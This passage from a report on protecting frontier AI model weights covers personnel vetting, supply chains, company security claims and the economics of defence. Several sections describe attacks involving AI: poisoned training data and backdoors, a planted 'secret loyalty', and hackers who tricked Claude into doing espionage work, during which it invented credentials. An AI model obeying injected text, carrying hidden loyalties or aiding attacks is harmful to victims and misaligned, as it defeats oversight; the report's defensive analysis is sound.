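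Two-person rules make security less dependent on each individual's honesty. Two people, at least one of them a top-level custodian, would have to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. At least two authorised people would have to be in the protected areas at all times, and anyone below the top level would need an escort.

In Sella Nevo's earlier example, there was an 18 per cent chance of a leak when ten employees could each copy the weights alone. If copying takes two employees, at least two have to be disloyal, and the chance falls to 1.6 per cent. But a foreign service that knows about this rule will try to recruit two people, or recruit one and trick another into approving a request that looks routine.

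Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private vetting can be good enough. Companies can use only records legally open to private parties, while governments can also consult intelligence files. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring. Nobody has settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard. To vet staff well enough, companies might need classified contracts, shared information or new laws.

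Ordinary government clearances aren't an easy solution either. Thiergart said in her talk that they take too long for the AI industry, and that a very large share of its technical staff are not American citizens. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering personnel security as well as hardware, software and buildings.

### Checking suppliers and data

An attacker who alters a chip in the factory can get around every protection built on top of it. To defend against this, companies would keep a list of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, use more than one supplier where possible, and hold subcontractors to the same rules. They would inspect critical parts with techniques such as X-rays and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery.

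Testing a sample of chips works much better against a bad batch than against a targeted attack. If an attacker alters one chip in a delivery of 10,000 and the company tests 100, the company has a 99 per cent chance of missing the altered chip. Using several suppliers is also difficult when so few companies make frontier AI chips.

Attackers could also use outside data, which may contain poisoned examples, text that tricks a model into ignoring its rules, or code written to fool an AI reviewer. The company would hold all outside data in a physically separate area while software screened it. People would review some or all of what the software flagged. The company would also record which version of the software had checked each dataset, so that it could rescan old data when detection improved.

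Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether detection will ever be good enough to stop a sophisticated attacker. Human review adds less than it seems to, because under the detailed rules people check only what the software has flagged or failed to process. They would probably never see poisoned data like that in the Phantom Transfer experiments, which even an informed filter mostly missed.

### What companies promise

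Companies' published commitments fall well below SL5. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 security standard since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard is meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not a state that specifically targets the company. In a 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

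In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. This made the difference between a promise and a recommendation more important, because outsiders can hold Anthropic only to the commitments it makes for itself.

### What companies say they have done

Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had started to limit the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold them. Both measures resemble parts of the SL5 draft. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 also has a section on the company's notable controls for protecting weights.

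In November 2026 the Financial Times reported newer measures, which Constantin summarised. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and separated private meeting rooms from public ones. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board.

Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly and monitors for insider risk. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

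The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, so these accounts are neither official commitments nor inspection results. If they are accurate, the measures should make it harder to wander into a meeting room, which is roughly what prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of doing at OpenAI. Turnstiles would do much less to stop someone attacking the weights from another country. Hiring former spies shows only that a company has access to the right experience.

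### What outsiders have found

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids, so her estimate may have been too high for some of them.

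The most recent estimate comes from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The report said security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter for the ratings, and Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

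According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. These are also the main measures in the SL5 draft.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt whether the company is at SL3 or slightly below it, because an outside reviewer can't see how many people can read the weights or whether two of them have to approve a transfer. But it doesn't show that Anthropic could keep out a determined state. Faisal reports that Anthropic, in its own August risk report, described sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier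 developer could reliably stop them.

Incidents are better evidence than ratings, although each covers only one route of attack. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented Hacktron's break-in as a sign of how vulnerable frontier developers are. But Hacktron reached code and not weights, so the break-in is better evidence about the protection of research secrets than about OpenAI's place on RAND's scale.

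The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a security failure at Anthropic in 2026. A few contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to get an access key, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The key gave them access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic reported that nobody took weights or customer data, and that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it learned of the problem from an outside tip, and a company that hopes to catch a state's agents will need to detect such breaches itself.

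Outsiders do not yet have an agreed procedure for settling these questions. Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for auditing AI companies' security as the seventh most important thing the field still has to develop. Irregular also sells such audits, but the dispute over Anthropic's rating is a good example of the problem Gekker and colleagues want to solve.

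## Should defences be built before serious attacks occur?

The case for building defences early combines four claims: strong defences take years to build, stolen weights can't be recalled, victims find some attacks late or never, and AI is making attacks cheaper. Economists and computer scientists have published good arguments for the opposite policy of spending modestly at first, then strengthening whatever attackers hit. Those arguments apply to many companies. Whether they apply to a frontier AI developer depends mostly on how much damage a single attack can do and whether anyone notices it.

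### What a late start costs

Arnold (2025) points out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while leading models improve in months. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add such protections on short notice. For example, a company that wants new security features in a chip has to approach the manufacturer while engineers are still designing the chip.

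Suppose that a serious attack has a 20 per cent chance of happening each year, and that defences take three years to build. The chance of at least one attack in n years is

1 − 0.8ⁿ.

A company that starts now is exposed for three years, so it has a 49 per cent chance of a serious attack before its defences are ready. If it starts in two years, it is exposed for five, and the chance is 67 per cent. The cost of delay also depends on how likely attacks are:

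| Annual chance of a serious attack | Start now | Start in one year | Start in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 20% | 49% | 59% | 67% |
| 40% | 78% | 87% | 92% |

A two-year delay adds 4 percentage points to the risk in the top row, 18 in the middle row and 14 in the bottom row. The increase is smaller in the bottom row than in the middle one because the attack there will probably come before the defences are ready, no matter when the company starts building them.

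Delay also saves money. If the defences cost $1 billion to build and $200 million a year to run, putting them off for two years saves $400 million in running costs and, at 5 per cent interest, about $93 million more. At a 20 per cent annual risk, the delay is worthwhile only if a serious attack would cost the company less than about $2.7 billion. At a 2 per cent risk, the figure is about $13 billion. Nobody knows the annual risk, so sensible people could use this calculation and disagree about when to start.

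Delay is much more dangerous when the risk is rising. If the annual chance of an attack is 10 per cent in the first year and grows by 10 points each year, starting now leaves a 50 per cent chance of an attack before the defences are ready, about the same as in the previous case. Waiting two years to start raises that chance to 85 per cent.

The claim that defences take years is convincing for buildings and chips, although Thiergart and colleagues founded their group to promote SL5, and nobody has yet built an SL5 site to test the timeline. The claim is wrong for many other defences. OpenAI took about 14 hours to fix its side of the flaw that Hacktron found, and a company can cut the number of people who can read its weights without building anything. These quick measures matter because even the company that starts now is exposed for three years. If they halve the annual risk to 10 per cent,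 its chance of an attack over those three years falls from 49 to 27 per cent.

### Permanent losses and unnoticed attacks

An AI developer can't disable stolen weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen credit card. The thief can make any number of copies and store them where no court or police force can reach them.

A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it. The theft of a model that will be out of date in a year may be expensive without being a lasting disaster. If the model can automate AI research, the loss is more likely to be permanent, because the thief can use it to develop successors. Theft is also harder to reverse than most other attacks. A developer that discovers tampering or deletion can restore an earlier copy, as long as it kept one it can trust.

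There is strong evidence that attacks are often discovered late. The SolarWinds hackers and Linwei Ding each went unnoticed for more than a year, and fast16 was not publicly analysed for about two decades. OpenAI found the recorder behind its television much faster, so late discovery isn't inevitable. But the typical delay may be longer than the known cases suggest, because they exclude attacks that nobody has found.

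Late discovery undermines the simplest argument for waiting, which is that no one has yet confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. If a company notices one in four serious attacks, the first one it notices will, on average, be the fourth it has suffered.

### Is AI making attacks cheaper?

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and told Claude they worked for security firms testing clients' defences.

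Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and its operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that rate, one person could supervise about two dozen such attacks at once.

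Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic doesn't name the victims. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it recommends Claude for defence, but it has little to gain from inventing a case in which spies tricked its product.

Later tests suggest that these limits are receding. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites March 2026 figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which show that over eighteen months the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. None finished it. In July, British and American government testers used a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert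 about 20 hours. With their safeguards switched off, the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, succeeded in one out of ten. Nobody can ban attackers from a model they run on their own computers, so the bans Anthropic could impose on the hackers it caught in 2025 would not work against them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from intelligence services to lone individuals. In a separate analysis of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI agents to work together, rather than for their technical skill.

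One group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. In the past, when defenders learned to detect a tool, spies had to do the work of building another. Anthropic argues that automation now shifts the extra work back to defenders, at least in theory.

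International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) describes a case found by Google in which attackers planned, built and ran an AI-assisted campaign in less than six hours and organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including access keys for AI services. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that Google also caught criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes they developed the exploit with AI, and may have stopped them before they could use it on a large scale.

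Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the campaigns seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. They conclude that AI doesn't yet get attackers into organisations with sound basic security. That may soon change. The criminals' exploit is an early sign, and Woodward and Rogoyski also report that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. But defenders can use the same models to search for flaws, and frontier developers get the best models first.

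Cheaper attacks are a strong reason to improve ordinary security quickly, such as by updating software, replacing passwords and watching for intruders. They are a weaker reason to build an SL5 site, which is meant to stop states that could already afford expensive attacks. AI could still make such a site more urgent by letting those states run more of their best operations, which a shortage of experts has so far helped limit.

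### How much should a company spend?

The best-known argument for restraint comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They considered a company that wants to protect some information. Let L be the chance that someone attacks multiplied by the damage if the attack succeeds, and let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security. The company's expected loss is then v × L. Spending z on security cuts the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company should choose the z that maximises

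[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

It should therefore stop spending when another dollar of security would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb solved this for two broad families of functions S. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeded 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss. An expected loss of $2 billion would justify spending at most about $736 million, and often much less.

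Diminishing returns explain why the limit is so low. In one simple case from their first family, spending z billion dollars reduces an expected loss of $2 billion to 2 ÷ (1 + 2z) billion. The first $500 million halves the loss, saving $1 billion. After that, each further dollar saves less than a dollar, and the next $500 million would save only $333 million. The company should therefore stop at $500 million, a quarter of its original expected loss.

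The second family gives another reason not to spend too eagerly, which is that protecting extremely vulnerable information may cost more than it saves. The company should then spend its money elsewhere. This might be true of a training method that hundreds of researchers already know. The weights are more promising to protect because few people need to copy them.

The 37 per cent figure depends on several assumptions. The company decides only once, so the model can't show when to act. The company cares only about the average outcome, not the risk, and it already has basic security, so there are no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets. The theft of an AI model that can automate AI research might fall under both exclusions.

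Fixed costs alone can raise the spending limit substantially. If protection requires a $500 million building before anything else can work, the limit in the same example rises from $736 million to about $1.24 billion. But a fixed cost may also be so high that the company should spend nothing.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applied to every function that met their conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it doesn't, by finding functions for which the best spending comes close to 50 per cent of the expected loss, or close to 100 per cent if one technical condition is relaxed. He started from threats that a company can remove completely by spending enough. Disconnecting a network might do that for some kinds of remote attack, but not for spies inside the building.

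The model also includes only the company's own losses. If a theft would bring an expected loss of $2 billion to the company and $10 billion to everyone else, the company's spending limit is still $736 million. The same formula gives a limit of about $4.4 billion for the combined loss. A company could therefore follow Gordon and Loeb's advice and still spend far too little from the public's point of view.

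Their work is a useful argument against the idea that a frightening enough loss justifies any precaution. It doesn't show that 37 per cent is the right limit for a frontier developer, or that such a developer should wait to build defences.

### Letting attackers find the weak points

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's *Iterated Weakest Link* model deals with timing. In each round, a defender chooses which of several threats to block. The attacker then carries out the cheapest remaining attack, if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack would cost, but the defender can only estimate it.

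Some uncertainty about the weakest link is a reason to block more threats if the defender has only one chance to build defences. But if the defender can add protection in later rounds, the same uncertainty can be a reason to block fewer threats at first, because each attack reveals a weak point and the defender can then fix only the ones that matter.

For example, say a company has ten possible weak points, each of which costs $1 million to fix. Only three are worth an attacker's trouble, but the company doesn't know which. Fixing all ten costs $10 million. If each attack does $1.5 million of damage, waiting for the three attacks and then fixing those weak points costs

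3 × ($1.5 million + $1 million) = $7.5 million.

Waiting is the better choice, even though the company could have afforded to prevent every attack.

The result reverses if an attack does $5 million of damage, because waiting then costs $18 million. Undetected attacks can also reverse it. If the company notices only half of the attacks, each weak point will on average suffer two before the company fixes it, and waiting will cost $12 million at $1.5 million an attack. If one of the three weak points gives access to the weights, the first attack on it may cost more than all ten repairs.

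A company can also pay to learn where its weaknesses are before anyone attacks. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the weakest-link model to security work during software development, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. If the company in the example spent $2 million on code reviews and red teams that correctly identified the three weak points, finding and fixing them would cost $5 million in total. That is cheaper than fixing everything or waiting, although real tests won't always find the right three.

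### Learning from each attack

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a defender who learns from attacks can do nearly as well as one who planned perfectly in advance.

Barth and colleagues model an attacker who moves through a system along a chain of routes, such as from a web server to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the routes, and every dollar spent on a route makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. They judge a defence by the attacker's return, which is the value of what the attacker gains divided by the cost of getting it. If the return is low enough, the attacker should turn to something more profitable.

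After each attack, the learning defender moves some of the budget towards the routes the attacker used. For example, a defender might start by splitting the budget evenly between two equally defensible routes, then increase a route's weight by half each time it is attacked. One attack would raise that route's share of the budget to 60 per cent, and a second attack on it would raise the share to 69 per cent. Shifting the budget gradually keeps the defender from overreacting to the latest attack.

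Over enough rounds, the attacker's return against the learner gets as close as the defender likes to the return against the best fixed plan. This holds even if the fixed planner knew every weakness from the start and the attacker can see exactly how the learner divides the budget, and it doesn't require the attacker to be rational. The learner also spends nothing on attacks that never come, which is an advantage when threat estimates are as unreliable as they are for AI.

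According to Barth and colleagues, waiting for attacks before building defences can work only if no single attack can be catastrophic, the defender can move money between defences without a penalty, and the defender can see how each attack happened.

A frontier developer protecting its weights might not meet any of the three conditions. The learning defender spends nothing on a route until someone uses it, so the first attacker to find a new route finds it undefended. The proof only guarantees good results on average over many rounds, and a company that loses its most valuable model in the first round can't undo that loss later. It also can't move money already spent on shielding a building into staff vetting, and it can't learn from a theft it doesn't notice.

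Using the attacker's return as the measure creates another problem when an attack could harm outsiders. Barth and colleagues imagine a discouraged attacker turning to a different organisation. That protects the first company, but the public gains little if the attacker steals an equally dangerous model from a competitor.

Distillation fits the same conditions much better. A distiller needs thousands or millions of answers, no single answer is disastrous to lose, and the developer can quickly move analysts from one suspicious pattern to another. Attacks that flood a service with junk traffic are similar. A company can sensibly improve its defences against these threats as attacks occur, while preparing in advance to protect its weights.

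Faster attackers don't necessarily invalidate the result, because the proof allows for an attacker who responds to every change in the defence. AI that helps intruders avoid detection is a greater problem, because it removes the information the defender learns from.

### What Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, the United States tried to protect a decisive technology, the atomic bomb, from the start of its development in the Manhattan Project. The project's security largely succeeded against Germany and Japan but failed against the Soviet Union.

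Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a plutonium core until it starts a chain reaction. The Soviet Union received the design from two sources, which made its scientists more confident that it wasn't a trick, and copied it for its first bomb. Spies also supplied methods of separating uranium, plans of the Oak Ridge plant, information about a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium-235.

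The theft also weakened an American and British effort to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. Because of that effort, a uranium bomb would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to make, but the plutonium design let it use the ore it had. Information about efficient training could similarly help a country that can't buy enough advanced AI chips.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which means the stolen secrets saved two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin is less sure that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he accepts that the secrets "surely saved much uncertainty".

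Soviet theft of nuclear secrets may have mattered even if it sped up the Soviet bomb by only a few years. Stalin had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but he backed one in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening. Nobody can know what he would have done without a bomb, but the case is a reasonable answer to the objection that a theft is harmless if the thief would have caught up anyway.

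Security at the Manhattan Project failed for several reasons. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, worried a great deal about Congress discovering its enormous budget. He later testified that the project's security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies but distrusted each other. The project also needed scarce scientists too badly to reject everyone with communist sympathies. Klaus Fuchs, one of the Soviet Union's two sources for the implosion design, had been a Communist Party activist in Germany. The other, Ted Hall, was a communist who offered to spy for the Soviet Union at 19.

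This history only partly supports early defence. The Manhattan Project had guarded sites and strict secrecy from early on, but some of its own workers still leaked secrets. They were fewer than one in a thousand of the workforce, and the defences were aimed largely at other people. A frontier developer could repeat the mistake by spending heavily on a closed network and very little on vetting.

But waiting for attacks to reveal the weak points would have been worse. American and British codebreakers identified Fuchs from decrypted Soviet messages in 1949, about eight years after he began spying, and he confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. The messages also exposed Hall, but the US government never charged him because it couldn't use them in court without revealing how it had got them. By the time the defenders learned where they were weak, the American monopoly on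 nuclear weapons had already ended.

Stolen AI weights could save a rival more work than the stolen atomic bomb design saved the Soviet Union, because anyone with enough chips can run the weights immediately, whereas the Soviets still had to build reactors and factories. However, a frontier model may not stay useful for years the way the bomb design did.

### Preparing now and switching on later

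A company can do the slow work early and leave the most disruptive restrictions switched off until it needs them. The SL5 group's six-month activation goal follows this approach.

An AI company could start early on the work that takes longest, including designing buildings, getting chip manufacturers to add security features, finding reliable suppliers and setting up a vetting programme. It could postpone rules that make daily work harder, such as moving researchers onto a closed network, severely limiting outgoing data and escorting visitors everywhere. The company would then pay for some protection it might never use, but its researchers could work normally in the meantime.

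The value of this option depends on how likely the company is to need it. In this example, full protection costs $1 billion, of which $300 million is for preparation, and a theft would cost $5 billion. At some point the threat may become serious, with a 20 per cent chance of theft each year from then on. A prepared company needs another six months to protect itself, during which it has an 11 per cent chance of a theft. An unprepared one needs three years and has a 49 per cent chance. The expected total costs, in millions of dollars, are:

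| Chance that the threat becomes serious | Build everything now | Prepare now, switch on later | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 423 | 344 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 914 | 1,720 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,405 | 3,096 |

Waiting is cheapest if the threat probably won't become serious, and building everything is cheapest if it almost certainly will. Preparation is cheapest in the middle row and second cheapest in the other two.

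The figures in the table apply if the company finishes its preparations before the threat becomes serious and recognises the change at once. If it recognises the change a year late, it is exposed for eighteen months instead of six, and the chance of a theft rises from 11 to 28 per cent. In the middle row, preparing would then cost about $1.36 billion, more than building everything now.

A company may never detect a serious attack, so it can't wait to detect one before activating SL5 defences. The capabilities of its own models are a better signal, because it can measure them. Thiergart and colleagues reserve SL5 for models that pass a capability threshold set by the company, and their main example is a lab approaching fully automated AI research. But activation takes six months, so the company has to act on a forecast of its next model's capabilities, and it should set the threshold low enough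 to allow for errors in the forecast.

Nobody has shown that a frontier developer can move to a closed network in six months. Even if the equipment had been ready for years, the move could fail because the staff had never worked on such a network. A company could test this by moving one team and one model onto a closed network for a few weeks, which would also show how much the restrictions slow the work.

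Activating SL5 can't recover weights already stolen, and it may leave a hidden backdoor inside the protected network. The company therefore needs the quick measures, signed copies of its models and good records of its training data well before it activates the rest.

There is little time to delay. A three-year programme begun in December 2026 would finish in December 2029, at the end of the SL5 group's target period and about a year or more after OpenAI expects to have automated researchers. On that schedule, the first automated researchers would have only the protection their developers could put in place sooner.

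## What does tighter security cost, and who should pay for it?

Strong security requires spending on guards and equipment. It can also slow research, keep useful findings from being published, shut out independent safety researchers, drive away foreign scientists and cast suspicion on people because of where they come from. An AI company bears some of these burdens itself, but many fall on people who have no say in its security policy.

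### Slower research

No frontier developer seems to have published a measurement of how much security slows its researchers. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data seriously harm legitimate work.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals, and new controls would slow its work by 10 per cent for a year. That would use up about 1.2 months of the lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the controls would have to cut that year's chance of a theft by more than 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6) to be worth it to the company. A company that estimated the chance at 10 per cent would refuse them even if they worked perfectly.

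Many security controls slow down very few people. Most researchers never need to copy the weights, so a company can restrict copying without getting in their way. The exception is a closed network, which affects everyone who works on it.

### Open publication and British universities

Universities face the conflict between security and openness most directly, because academics build their careers on publishing. In April 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a report on threats from hostile states to British AI research. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*, the report named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the greatest threats. It also found that journals often reject papers whose authors withhold their data or code, which pushes academics to release material that a hostile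 state could use. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* gives the example of tools for countering the misuse of AI, which attackers could study to evade detection.

Other weaknesses had little to do with publishing. Awareness of the threat was patchy, and academics had little incentive to follow government guidance that wasn't binding. Those short of funds sometimes accepted money from dubious sources.

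Most of the institute's 13 recommendations wouldn't make science less open. *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), published by the co-authors' university, Cardiff, lists regular government advice on which foreign institutions are high-risk, more money for the team that advises on collaborations, and security training for new staff and research students as a condition of grants.

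Two of the institute's recommendations would make science less open. Universities would assess the risks of AI research before publishing it, and the government would work with journals to reduce their bias towards openly available research. The effect on openness would depend on who assesses the research and what happens when they find a risk. Removing one sensitive dataset from a paper does little harm, though it makes the results harder to check. A two-month review of every paper would seriously burden such a fast-moving field, and academics might avoid it by choosing safer topics.

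Open publication also helps defenders. Souly and colleagues warned every developer at once by publishing their finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model.

Secrecy also doesn't protect universities from some threats. Wired-Gov's *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* (2025) describes how three Chinese officials threatened employees of Sheffield Hallam University in April 2024 and demanded that the university halt a research project on alleged forced labour in China. The project was not about AI, and because the officials wanted to stop the research rather than steal it, the university needed managers who were willing to refuse. The same commentary warns that research security will become a box-ticking exercise unless academics' attitudes change.

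### Access for outside safety researchers

Independent researchers need access to a model to test whether it is safe, but every outsider with an account gives an attacker another route in. RUSI, a British defence think tank, has proposed a matrix that grades how much each level of access exposes. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, an article in Compare the Cloud, says that even low-level access can help an attacker map a system. It says permission to change a model's internals is especially dangerous because an adversary could alter the model's behaviour without setting off an alarm. Evaluators may also keep access they no longer need, because there is no standard procedure for revoking it.

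Most of these problems have ordinary solutions. A company can give evaluators accounts that expire, let them inspect the weights but not change them, and have them work on its premises. Keeping evaluators out altogether would make theft a little harder, but it would make subversion much harder to find. Lamerton and Roger's auditors, who couldn't look at the weights, found the secret loyalty only when they already knew whom it served.

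### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage. It brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, most of which failed, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*.

Some of these cases weren't about stolen secrets. Asia Times reports that in January 2021 the authorities arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, for allegedly concealing posts in China when he applied for a government grant. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. Universities also acted on suspicion. China Hands' *Reverse Brain Drain* (2023) describes how Yale suspended Haifan Lin, a stem cell researcher. Nearly 100 faculty members signed a letter objecting that there was no evidence of wrongdoing. The Justice Department later dropped its investigation, and Yale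 ended the suspension.

The department closed the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said "genuine national-security concerns" had motivated the department, but he worried about the "chilling atmosphere" for scientists.

In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues tried to measure that effect. They tracked who had moved abroad using the institutions listed on more than 200 million scientific papers, and surveyed more than 1,300 academics of Chinese heritage in the United States. According to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. Of the academics surveyed, 61 per cent had considered leaving and 45 per cent were avoiding federal grant applications.

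The 75 per cent figure doesn't measure how many people the programme itself drove away. Departures were already rising before 2018, and the pandemic and China's own recruitment programmes could have affected them too. Most of the scientists still intended to stay. The survey answers are more direct evidence of fear, although scientists who felt strongly about the subject may have been more likely to respond. The study covers academics in every field, and AI companies can offer far higher pay to keep people.

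A security programme that drives researchers to China can defeat its own purpose, because the researchers take their knowledge with them without stealing anything. The computer scientist Kai Li told Physics World that losing talent to other countries is itself a national security problem.

Investigating people by origin is also an inefficient way to find spies. Suppose an AI company employs 1,000 people from China, two of whom are spies, and an investigation flags 90 per cent of spies and 5 per cent of innocent people. It would flag about 52 employees, about 50 of them innocent. It would also miss any spy among the rest of the staff.

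The alternative is to vet people according to what they can access and what they do, as the SL5 draft proposes. Its rules would have covered Linwei Ding without singling out his colleagues from China. But such rules still burden people with family abroad more, because they have more foreign contacts to report. A company can reduce that harm by treating reports as routine and letting employees challenge decisions against them.

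### Secrecy can hide misconduct

Rules that stop a spy from seeing a company's training data also stop colleagues from seeing what an executive does with it. An executive who can override security controls could give a model a secret loyalty, and under tight secrecy few people would see it happen.

Limiting access to training data makes leaks less likely, but it also makes it easier for an executive to tamper with the data unnoticed. Suppose each person who can see the data has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the tampering. If 200 people can see the data, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them notices (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If only ten can, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

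A company can avoid some of this trade-off by giving people the power to inspect without the power to copy or change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, which record who did what in a form that nobody can secretly edit. A security team could review the logs without being able to copy the weights. The two-person rule in the SL5 draft is another check, as long as it applies to executives too. It is weaker if the second person works for the first and is afraid to refuse.

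Someone outside the executive's control therefore has to see the results. The six companies that signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 promised to use external auditors and independent board committees. Both could help, but the company pays the auditor, and directors may depend on the chief executive for information. Employees also need a safe way to report misconduct to someone outside the company. A 2025 California law protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

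Government secrecy can concentrate power as well. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the government's unpublished rules for frontier models. Critics warned that Washington might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start. Congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian agency in charge.

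There is a good case for keeping some tests secret, because a published test of hacking ability might teach people how to hack or help a company train its model to pass. It is much harder to justify hiding which models the rules cover or how a company can appeal.

### Why companies may spend too little

A company that slows down to improve its security may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Suppose strict controls cost a company 4 in slower work and save it 6 in expected losses from theft. If only one of two companies adopts them, it also loses 5 in sales to the other. The company's gain or loss is then:

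| | Rival adopts controls | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts controls** | 2 | −3 |
| **Company doesn't** | 5 | 0 |

The company is better off without the controls whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither adopts them and each ends up with 0, although each would gain 2 if both adopted them. A rule binding both companies would solve the problem, but an American rule can't bind a developer in China.

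The companies also depend on each other's security. If five companies have similar models, a thief needs to rob only one. If each has a 10 per cent chance of theft, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 41 per cent. That chance falls only to 38 per cent if one company halves its risk, but to 23 per cent if all five do.

Companies also have little commercial reason to prevent harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a stolen model. Banerjee and Aarne expect market incentives to be too weak to get the necessary work against tampering funded. Reputation and the fear of losing a valuable model do push companies to spend something on security, as their recent hiring from intelligence agencies suggests. But protecting their own business may require much less than protecting the public.

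### What governments could do, and who should pay

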